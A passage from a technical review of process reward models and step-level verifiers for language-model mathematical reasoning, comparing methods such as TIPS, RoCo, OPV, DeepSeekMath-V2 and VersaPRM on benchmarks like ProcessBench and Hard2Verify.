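The left side is how much information the model's written thinking contains about which steps are correct. H(D) is the uncertainty about the final answer before the model starts thinking, H(e) is the uncertainty corresponding to an error rate of e in its verdicts, and H(D | steps) is the uncertainty about the final answer that would remain if one knew which steps were correct.

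Suppose that half the solutions are right and the model can't tell which without thinking. H(D) is then 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, H(e) is 0.47 bits. If knowing the steps would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the answer, the thinking must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The guarantee weakens when many right answers rest on wrong steps, as in the tank solution. It also covers only the presence of that information, which the model still has to turn into accurate marks.

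In practice, training on 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507's first-error F1 from 60.3 to 85.2, above the prompted QwQ-32B's 83.7 and 2.7 points below o1-mini. However, the starting score seems too low. With prompting alone, the model scored 52.1 on grade-school problems and 70.1 on the harder MATH problems, which suggests that it struggled partly with the form of the task. An earlier Qwen3-4B scored 73.6 in Sun and colleagues' tests, and the gain over that score would be about 12 points.

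The improvement did not come from getting better at mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained two copies of the version of the model that answers without extended thinking, one to solve problems and the other to judge solutions with TIPS. The solver's F1 fell from 63.8 to 62.8, while the judge's rose to 77.7. This complicates Feng and colleagues' finding that learning to solve problems also improves judging, although Feng's team started from a base model.

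The gains from training depended on written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the same model output its marks immediately, training added only 0.7 points. They also retrained the model with two older methods that learn step scores from outcome labels without written reasoning. Even with 197,000 solutions, the retrained models scored only 45.3 and 41.5.

TIPS can fail when the model is already weak at checking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting final answers, but its F1 peaked early and then declined. It may have learned to detect that a solution was wrong without identifying why. The gains were also smaller for software agents that use tools, whose errors were harder to locate because an agent can fail by leaving out an action without taking any clearly wrong step. Accuracy at finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points for these agents.

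Fan and colleagues also had two annotators read 60 checks by the TIPS model without extended thinking. The model handled the first error correctly in 47 of them and gave a correct explanation in 38, so about one in five of its correct verdicts came with a faulty explanation. This matters if a person will act on the feedback.

### RoCo: labels from a model's internal routing

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of free labels in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 out of 128. The router assigns every expert a probability, and the total probability of the chosen experts indicates how decisive the choice was.

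Deng and colleagues' method, RoCo, computes three figures for each step: the average of this total over the whole step (M), its average over the first three tokens (H), and how much it varies within the step (D). It rescales each to run from 0 to 1 within the solution and combines them into a confidence score:

C = M + H − D

RoCo-Rethink uses the score to find the model's least confident step, then has the model keep everything before that step and rewrite the rest, up to three times. RoCo-PRM is a 7B model fine-tuned to predict Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores from the text alone, so it can choose the step to rewrite in any model's work. Averaged over six tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and logic, RoCo-Rethink beat the best alternative by 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the model. RoCo-PRM beat the best competing PRM by 1.4 to 1.7 points.

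These gains are consistent, but the signal behind them is weak. Deng and colleagues measured how often a predictor based on routing rates a bad step as more suspicious than a good one. The result ranged from about 0.50 to 0.64, where chance would give 0.5. The labels for good and bad steps came from other PRMs, so those models' mistakes also affect the result.

Two of Deng and colleagues' examples show when a weak signal can still help. In one, John buys blue ties at $40 each for $200, and twice as many red ties at $60 each. In step 3, the model wrongly subtracted 40 from 200 to get the cost of the red ties. RoCo picked step 2, which had no mistake, but rewriting from there still removed the mistake in step 3, and after two attempts the model reached the right total of $800. In the other example, about the profit on a house, the mistake was in step 2 and RoCo picked step 3, so the rewritten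 solution kept the mistake and reached the same wrong answer.

Rewriting only requires a starting point at or before the error, so it can work even when the chosen step is too early to count as correct under first-error F1. RoCo's scores are also relative to the rest of the solution. Even an error-free solution has a least confident step, so the method can't identify a solution as error-free without a further threshold. Deng and colleagues did not test RoCo on ProcessBench.

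### Step accuracy and choosing answers

Despite its low first-error F1, uPRM did about as well as supervised PRMs at best-of-8 selection. In its developers' test, ten PRMs each chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to each problem in three mathematics sets. The table shows the results for four of these PRMs alongside their average F1 on ProcessBench.

| PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
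|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 60.0 |
| uPRM | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 60.6 |
| At least one of the eight right | – | 69.1 |

All ten PRMs have accuracies between 60.0 and 60.8. In this table, a difference of 47 points in F1 corresponds to a difference of 0.6 points in accuracy, which is less than the variation between repeated runs on some of the problem sets. uPRM's supervised counterpart scored 60.0, so the human labels made no measurable difference. Skywork-PRM-7B has the highest accuracy, although its F1 on Omni-MATH is only 21.0.

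The PRMs could have done better, since at least one solution was right for 69.1% of the problems. But the comparison doesn't include majority voting or a random choice as a baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with the same generator, majority voting slightly outperformed two PRMs with very different F1 scores. Quite possibly none of the ten PRMs does much better than either baseline here, in which case we can't learn much from their equal scores about the value of finding errors.

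Fan and colleagues ran a similar test on five sets of problems with a weaker generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and this time the verifiers differed. All six verifiers in the table use 4B models from the same series.

| Verifier | Writes out reasoning | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitPRM, outcome labels | No | 41.5 | 68.8 |
| SCAN, Monte Carlo labels | No | 61.7 | 69.2 |
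| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | Yes | 60.3 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | Yes | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | Yes | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Yes | 85.2 | 73.3 |
| Majority voting | – | – | 67.8 |
| At least one of the eight right | – | – | 78.1 |

SCAN and the prompted thinking model have almost the same F1, but the thinking model, which writes out its reasoning, is 3.6 points better at choosing answers. F1 also makes little difference among verifiers of the same kind. TIPS raised the thinking model's F1 by 25 points but its best-of-8 accuracy by only half a point.

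A likely explanation is that a verifier that reasons can work out the answer itself and then look for a solution that matches. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is much better at maths than the model whose solutions it was judging, and correctly answers 80% of AIME 2026 problems on its own. A user with access to it might get better results by having it solve the problems directly.

The same caution applies to uPRM's best result. uPRM raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy from 14.6% with a single attempt to 31.7% with up to 256 attempts per problem, and its best search method beat majority voting by 6.9 points. But uPRM is a 14B model scoring the output of a 1B model, and majority voting was much harder to beat with larger generators.

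uPRM's developers conclude that a reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness, and point out that uPRM also works well as a reward in training. That is fair as far as choosing answers goes, but rewriting a solution from the step a verifier rejects would be a more direct test of what locating an error is worth. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, RoCo found the best place to restart in 58% of wrong solutions, compared with 51% for a random choice, and even that small advantage improved the final answers.

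## Competition proofs: the Hard2Verify and OPV-Bench tests

Nearly all the problems in the tests discussed so far have a short final answer, so a verifier can work out the answer itself and check more closely any solution that reaches a different one. This doesn't work for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion and only the argument can be wrong. Two tests from late 2025, Hard2Verify and OPV-Bench, include many proofs. Prompted reasoning models did best on Hard2Verify, and a verifier trained on expert labels did best on OPV-Bench.

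### How Hard2Verify works

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), at Salesforce, built *Hard2Verify* from 80 recent competition problems, including some from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote step-by-step solutions. The team removed badly formatted solutions, leaving 200 with 1,860 steps in total. About 79% of these solutions answer open-ended questions, compared with 10% in ProcessBench.

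Fifty-two annotators, most with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked every step with access to the official solutions. Each solution then went through three rounds of review. The annotators found 780 wrong steps, and the published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions are fully correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

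The annotators mark strictly, counting a step as wrong if it skips a case, makes an unjustified leap, or uses a theorem without meeting its conditions. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. The annotators rejected that step, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B, acting as a verifier, accepted it. A step is also wrong if it relies on an earlier error, so in the coat problem the mistaken £16 discount would make the next step, £80 + £16 = £96, wrong too.

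### First-error results

The table gives first-error F1 on Hard2Verify, with ProcessBench scores from earlier tests where they exist.

| Verifier | Hard2Verify | First errors found | Correct solutions accepted | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 69.7 | 62.7% | 78.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 60.6 | 49.4% | 78.6% | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompted | 50.5 | 36.7% | 81.0% | – |
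| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 45.4 | 32.3% | 76.2% | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 28.1% | 55.6% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 32.5 | 25.6% | 44.4% | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 26.8 | 15.8% | 88.1% | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 16.4 | 10.1% | 42.9% | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 2.5 | 1.3% | 97.6% | 58.0 |

Qwen's 72B PRM loses 41 points between the two tests. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which were not fine-tuned as verifiers, lose 38 and 50 points. The PRM's drop is therefore better explained by the difficulty of the new test than by a trained verifier failing outside its training data.

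The PRM also keeps its lead over the general Qwen model of its own size and generation, by 21 points here and 17 on ProcessBench, so training on step labels still helped on much harder problems. Using a newer model helped more. Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than half the PRM's size, beats it by 13 points with only a prompt.

The PRM figures are less certain than the others because Pandit and colleagues seem to have scored Qwen's PRMs on only half the benchmark. The PRMs' percentages are consistent with 18 correct and 82 wrong solutions, while the prompted models' are consistent with 42 and 158. With only 18 correct solutions, accepting one more would raise the acceptance rate by 5.6 percentage points.

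Pandit and colleagues describe scores below 50 as worse than random guessing. This is too harsh for the first-error task, where a guesser must also name the right step. A verifier that rejected half the solutions at random and guessed which of about nine steps held the first error would score around 10.

Prompt wording matters more here than in Khalifa and colleagues' tests, where it changed F1 by 3 to 4 points. When the prompt asked for a verdict on every step, and the first "no" counted as the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

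### Approving almost everything

Most weak verifiers fail by approving nearly every step. When judging steps one by one, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught 10% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 caught 14% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44%, and GPT-5 caught 79% while accepting 94% of the correct ones. The ranking roughly follows how well the models solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need a certain level of solving ability to check proofs well.

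Qwen's 72B PRM flagged at least one step in 78% of the wrong solutions, but the first step it flagged was the first error in only 28%. It also flagged at least one step in 44% of the correct solutions.

Fine-tuning can make a newer model less lenient. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B with FARE-20B, a verifier fine-tuned from it on 2.5 million examples. First-error F1 on Hard2Verify was 31.4 before fine-tuning and 41.5 after. But they ran the original model at its lowest reasoning setting. Pandit and colleagues ran it at the highest and got 45.3, so longer reasoning may help as much as the fine-tuning did.

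Zhou and colleagues also adjusted the verifier's strictness directly. A verifier usually writes one paragraph about each step, and they found that its internal state just before the paragraph already indicates whether it is leaning towards accepting or rejecting the step. They averaged that state over cases where the verifier rightly rejected a wrong step, and subtracted the average over cases where it wrongly accepted one. Adding the difference to the verifier's internal state as it runs makes it stricter, and an adjustment calculated similarly from correct steps makes it more lenient. A small classifier predicts whether the solution is right, and this prediction determines which adjustment is used.

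The method raised FARE-20B's F1 from 41.5 to 51.1, and the share of first errors the model found from 28.5% to 37.3%. Zhou and colleagues call it training-free because the verifier's weights stay the same. It still uses 11,000 labelled solutions, so someone with no step labels can't use it.

### More computation and newer models

Longer thinking helps on Hard2Verify. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised gpt-oss-120B's step-level F1, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps, from 61.5 to 74.6. Pandit and colleagues also took majority votes over 4 to 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B, but saw almost no improvement. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so several quick checks can't replace a careful one.

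Later work suggests that the voting caused more of the problem than the repetition did. If only one reading in four catches a subtle error, a majority vote discards the finding. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120B list errors independently and then debate them, under a moderator that couldn't see the proof. The best single copy had a step-level F1 of 69.3, and the group reached 82.3. Majority voting did much worse than discussion in all their groups, while pooling every error that any copy reported gave most of the benefit.

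Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, also count a step as wrong if any run flags it. After eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini with an ordinary prompt found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. This approach also raises more false alarms, which they reduce by checking the proof in blocks. Unlike Graph of Verification, their method first has the model rewrite the proof so that each block states its own premises and conclusion. It found about as many wrong steps as the ordinary prompt and wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Even without the block-by-block check, the rewritten proofs were easier to judge than the originals.

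Errors in research mathematics are even harder to find. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Barkallah and colleagues also ran a smaller test with the newer GPT-5.5, using 16 proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single run found 66% of the errors with block checking and 54% without it, at nearly the same precision.

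The newest models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's Hard2Verify results. With Pandit and colleagues' step-level prompt, GPT-5 scored 85.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 85.3. Wang and colleagues' own prompt gave GPT-5.4 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 with the original prompt, so the change of prompt probably explains some of the gap. Under the new prompt, the model is supposed to report only specific, well-supported faults, which may lead it to omit some real ones.

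### Models checking their own proofs

Self-checking is especially risky with proofs because there is no answer key to expose a misunderstanding shared by the solver and the checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worst at finding errors in its own solutions. This may not be bias towards its own solutions, because GPT-5 was also worst at finding Gemini's errors. Both models were best at finding Claude Sonnet 4's errors.

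Pandit and colleagues also compared how many steps each model wrote correctly with how many it judged correctly when checking its own solutions. The second number was higher on most problems, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. The baseline is low, though, because a model that approved every step would be right about all the steps it had written correctly, and so would tie without finding any errors.

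### OPV: training on the uncertain cases

OPV, from Wu and colleagues, is the best evidence in this area that expert labels still help a reasoning model. It is a verifier fine-tuned from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Another model first condenses a long chain of thought into a short solution, dropping dead ends and repeated calculations. OPV then identifies the first wrong step and explains the error. The shorter text is easier for both the verifier and the human annotators to follow.

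Training ran in rounds:

1. The current verifier judged each solution several times. If eight verdicts split into three for step 4, three for "no error" and two for step 5, the consistency score was 3/8, or 0.375.
2. Experts labelled the solutions with low consistency, plus a smaller number of high-consistency ones to catch confident mistakes.
3. Wu and colleagues sampled written checks from OPV and other strong models, kept those that matched the experts' error positions, and fine-tuned OPV on them. They also used reinforcement learning.

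The reward in reinforcement learning gives partial credit for a near miss:

R = −1 if the verifier is wrong about whether the solution contains an error

R = λᵈ otherwise

Here d is the distance in steps between the predicted and true error, and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, predicting the exact step would score 1, a neighbouring step 0.5 and a step two places away 0.25.

The project produced more than 40,000 expert-annotated solutions. Wu and colleagues set aside 2,202 of them as OPV-Bench, which covers school, competition and undergraduate mathematics and has about equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions. The table gives accuracy with eight votes and no reference answers.

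| Verifier | OPV-Bench, exact step | OPV-Bench, any error detected | ProcessBench, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPV-32B | 71.9% | 83.1% | 80.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | 61.7% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview, prompted | 61.0% | 75.2% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 57.9% | 75.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.1% | 63.4% | 76.7% |

In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, which counts any detected error as a success, OPV had an F1 of 83.1 and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview had 76.3. Their F1 combines precision and recall on correct solutions, so it gives lenient verifiers higher scores than first-error F1 does. A verifier that approved every solution would score about 67. For finding the exact step, OPV's F1 was 74.7, compared with 71.1 for the model it started from.

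Measured by accuracy, the gain from training is larger, at 10 points for finding the exact step and 14 for detecting any error. Together, the accuracies and F1 scores imply that the original model approved about 55% of faulty solutions and OPV about 15%. False rejections of correct solutions rose from about 7% to 18%. The gain appeared only after a lot of labelling. An early version of OPV found the exact step 60.9% of the time, slightly less often than the original model, and a later version reached 64.4%.

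On ProcessBench, the larger prompted models beat OPV, so it is hard to tell how much of OPV's lead on OPV-Bench comes from better checking and how much from learning that benchmark's conventions. OPV's annotators excused a flaw if two or three sentences could fix it, which is nearly the opposite of Hard2Verify's rule. The other models had instructions to examine every small inference. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b rejected about 27% of correct solutions, perhaps including some with flaws that the annotators had excused.

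OPV has practical uses outside its own benchmark. Wu and colleagues ran it on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public training set whose creators had checked only the final answers. It flagged 53,700 as faulty, and experts upheld 44 of the 50 flags they examined, so about 7% of the set probably contains a faulty argument. Two of the six false alarms arose because the summary left out part of a valid argument. OPV also helped to choose answers on the AIME 2025, where weighting eight votes by its approval rates raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy from 63.8% to 68.0%, a gain of about one problem in 30.

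### DeepSeekMath-V2: scores for whole proofs

Experts can also label training data for a verifier without marking individual steps. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians give each proof a single score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier writes an analysis and predicts the score. If the expert's score is s and the prediction is s′, the verifier's accuracy reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

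Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0.5 gets full marks even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the accuracy reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

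*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows that the loophole matters in practice. On its proof-checking test, models often reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 65.1 when its explanation also had to be right.

The meta-verifier also reduced the need for human labels. DeepSeek's verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotators entirely.

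DeepSeek used the verifier's scores to train a model that writes proofs and checks them itself. With a large amount of computation, the model solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs, and for every problem the model fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 of its own checks. A verifier that approved everything would have been little use in the search for these proofs. But the results don't show how much better this verifier is than a prompted model, since DeepSeek trained the proof writer as well.

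### Formal proof checking in Lean

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, does the final check without a language model. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules of its logic. Barkallah and colleagues say this works so well because each statement has exactly one meaning and a proof consists of separate units with explicit premises, which the checker can take one at a time. The checker needs no step labels, and a persuasive style can't influence it.

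The difficulty is expressing the mathematics in Lean. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs, has reached medal standard at the IMO. But *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) predicts that people and models will keep grading most proofs in ordinary language until Lean covers much more of research mathematics. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues wrote that formalising a research result could take months or years of expert work, even with substantial AI help.

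Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a translator types x < 2 where the problem has x < 20, and another condition is x > 3. No number satisfies both, so any conclusion follows from them, however absurd, and Lean will accept the proof. A person or a model still has to compare the code with the original problem.

Even a faithful statement doesn't settle whether the original written proof was sound, because a model that translates the proof into Lean may repair a gap or substitute a different argument. A translation can also fail only because the model couldn't complete it. For example, step 2 of the tank solution, translated as the equation 16/64 = 1/4, passes despite its error because the equation is true. Lean would expose the mistake only if the model also wrote down the rule behind the step, that a digit appearing above and below the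 line can be struck out, and tried to prove it.

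## Moving a mathematical reward model to law, logic and other subjects

Step labels are easiest to obtain in mathematics, where many problems have answer keys and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof. A developer who needs a verifier for legal or medical reasoning would therefore like to train one on mathematics and use it unchanged. ThinkPRM, which writes out its reasoning, did well on physics and programming after training only on mathematical solutions, but PRMs that only output scores have more trouble outside mathematics.

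### VersaPRM: labels in fourteen subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematical PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. It chose answers by weighted majority voting, which adds up the PRM's scores for all the solutions that reach each answer, so one solution scored 0.9 beats three that agree on another answer but score 0.2 each. The PRMs improved on ordinary majority voting in mathematics and physics, but made almost no difference in history or philosophy.

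The team then built a PRM for all 14 subjects:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions that were not in the test.
2. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct looked for the first bad step in each solution. Its instructions defined good and bad steps and included the correct answer.
3. The team labelled all the steps before the first bad one as correct and discarded everything after it. This gave them about 84,000 labelled solutions.
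4. They fine-tuned a Llama PRM on these labels, having already trained it on PRM800K.

The labels are noisy. When Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "no error" labels and 70% of the others. When the labeller wasn't given the definitions and the correct answer, agreement fell to 7% and 62%. They removed both at once, so it isn't clear which mattered more. But a user checking a new solution has no correct answer to supply, so this labeller would probably have made a poor prompted verifier.

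The next table shows the percentage of questions that majority voting answered correctly with 16 solutions each, and how many points each PRM added.

| Subject | Majority voting | Qwen PRM, PRM800K | Llama PRM, PRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +4.8 | +3.0 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Biology | 75.4 | +0.3 | +1.0 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +7.9 |
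| Philosophy | 44.8 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

VersaPRM started out as the Llama PRM in the fourth column, so the last two columns show what the new labels added. In law they were worth 7 points, or about ten of the 145 questions. (The paper's abstract gives the Qwen PRM a gain of 1.3 points in law, but that figure belongs to Math-Shepherd's PRM.)

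Some of the gain might have come from the PRM getting used to MMLU-Pro's format. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only their mathematical data and another on an equally large random sample of all the subjects. The second did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the variety of subjects helps.

Another version skipped PRM800K and started from the ordinary Llama model. It was worse at mathematics but about as good in the other subjects, so PRM800K's human labels had contributed little or nothing there.

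However, VersaPRM's training data covered all 14 subjects, so the experiment did not test it on an unfamiliar one. The experiment shows that new labels can fix a PRM that fails outside mathematics, but not that a PRM can work there without them. It also did not compare VersaPRM with a prompted verifier.

The new labels may not need to be step labels either. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used VersaPRM's data to train verifiers from the same base models on either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave the better score-only verifier in mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, but outcome labels worked just as well across the 14 subjects. The best verifier overall was trained only on outcome labels and wrote out a check of the whole solution.

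Lee and colleagues blame the noise in the step labels and the length of the solutions. A PRM raises more false alarms on long solutions. Long solutions also more often recover from an early mistake, so a PRM that correctly flags the mistake may reject a correct final answer. VersaPRM's gains on these questions probably come more from training on the right subjects than from labels showing which steps were wrong.

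### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar solutions

PRMs can struggle with new material within mathematics too. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, give two reasons: the questions may differ from those in training, as Olympiad problems differ from school ones, and the solutions may follow an unfamiliar style. On a puzzle about five numbers and the sums of their pairs, for example, GPT-4o tended to analyse and calculate, Qwen's 72B model set up equations, and its 1.5B model tried out numbers and got the answer wrong. A PRM trained on only one of these styles may misjudge the others.

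RetrievalPRM addresses this by giving the PRM similar solved problems as references. A small language model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system picks the stored questions whose lists are closest to the new question's. If the new question asks how many seconds there are in 5.5 minutes, the system might find one about 7.8 minutes, with a solution whose steps are already labelled. It then searches the solutions to the closest questions for steps similar to the one being checked. Searching the questions first avoids false matches, since a step about "p" could refer to a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

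Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B PRM on PRM800K with these examples in its input, and trained other versions with only some of the examples or none. These are the models' first-error F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Examples provided | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
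| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The examples helped most on GSM8K, even though its problems are the easiest, and least on MATH. The PRM was trained only on MATH problems, whereas the stored examples also included GSM8K problems from the Math-Shepherd data. This pattern supports the idea that unfamiliar questions are part of the problem. The evidence about style is weaker, because Zhu and colleagues illustrate its effect with the number puzzle but don't measure it separately.

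Retrieval still requires labels, since someone has to label the stored solutions. Using the method in law would require a collection of labelled legal arguments. Zhu and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, and even in mathematics RetrievalPRM's average of 65.8 is below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which doesn't retrieve examples.

### Training on formal logic and proofs

Formal tools can label steps cheaply and exactly, but only in formal languages. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a PRM trained on such steps also gets better at checking ordinary prose. Their method, FoVer, was mentioned earlier as a source of labels.

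Half of the 40,000 training steps come from logic puzzles, and the solver Z3 checked them. Suppose a puzzle contains the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", and a model concludes C from B and the first rule. Z3 looks for a case in which B and the first rule are true but C is false. It finds one, so the step is wrong, even though C would follow from B and the second rule. The other half come from formal proofs about school-level word problems, and the proof checker Isabelle labelled them.

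Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these steps. They then had each PRM choose among seven solutions to problems in ordinary language, and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning. The figures are the percentages of problems answered correctly.

| Task | Llama, untuned | Llama, tuned | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
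| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| College-level questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Timetables, tracking objects, sorting words | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Kamoi and colleagues consider the tasks in the last three rows unlike the training tasks. Llama made large and statistically significant gains in two of these rows, while none of Qwen's gains was significant. In one timetable problem, a witness saw Sarah at work from 11am to 2pm, but a solution wrongly concluded that she could have visited an art show during those hours. Untuned Llama scored that step 0.94, and the tuned version scored it 0.06.

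These results are good evidence of transfer from formal symbols to prose, but weaker evidence of transfer to new subjects. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is similar to the logic puzzles in the training data, and a timetable problem contains all the facts needed to solve it. The college-level questions depend more on outside knowledge, and Llama's score on them fell by two points. Kamoi and colleagues also don't compare their PRMs with majority voting, and the mathematical PRMs in Zeng and colleagues' tests barely improved on it.

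The tuned Llama model also became stricter than necessary. It gave a score of 0.68 to an intermediate step that rounded 5.444... to 5.44, while the untuned model gave the same step 1.00. The tuned model could also penalize harmless approximations in law or medicine.

In a smaller test of the same idea, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained on artificial symbolic problems. Training on 20,000 examples raised its average F1 on the mathematics in ProcessBench from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still very low.

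*LeanPRM* matches the formal labels more closely to the text the verifier will read. Claude models write each step of a proof both in prose and in Lean, and Lean checks the formal version. A second model then tries to filter out failures caused only by the Lean code. The verifier trains only on the prose. The next table compares this verifier with the same Qwen3-4B model trained for equally long on PRM800K. Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on faulty ones. IMO-GradingBench contains graded answers to Olympiad problems.

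| Verifier | ProcessBench, F1 | Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy | IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

Even within mathematics, a small verifier benefits most from labels that resemble its task. PRM800K helped more with solutions like those it contains, and LeanPRM's data helped more with proofs. Claude Fable 5.1, with only a prompt, beat both trained models on all three tests. The Lean-based labels contain errors. Before the final filtering, an AI judge read 47 proofs labelled incorrect and found no mistake in 20. The filtering removed the worst categories, but many of the remaining flagged steps may still be correct.

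Theory gives little assurance that such a verifier will work in a very different subject. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) derives an error bound that grows with the difference between the training and test steps. Formal logic and legal prose are so different that the bound would allow almost any error rate.

### FUSE: combining verifiers without labels

Someone with a new task and no labels can also combine several existing verifiers, but it is hard to know which ones to trust. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each one is from how often the verifiers agree with one another.

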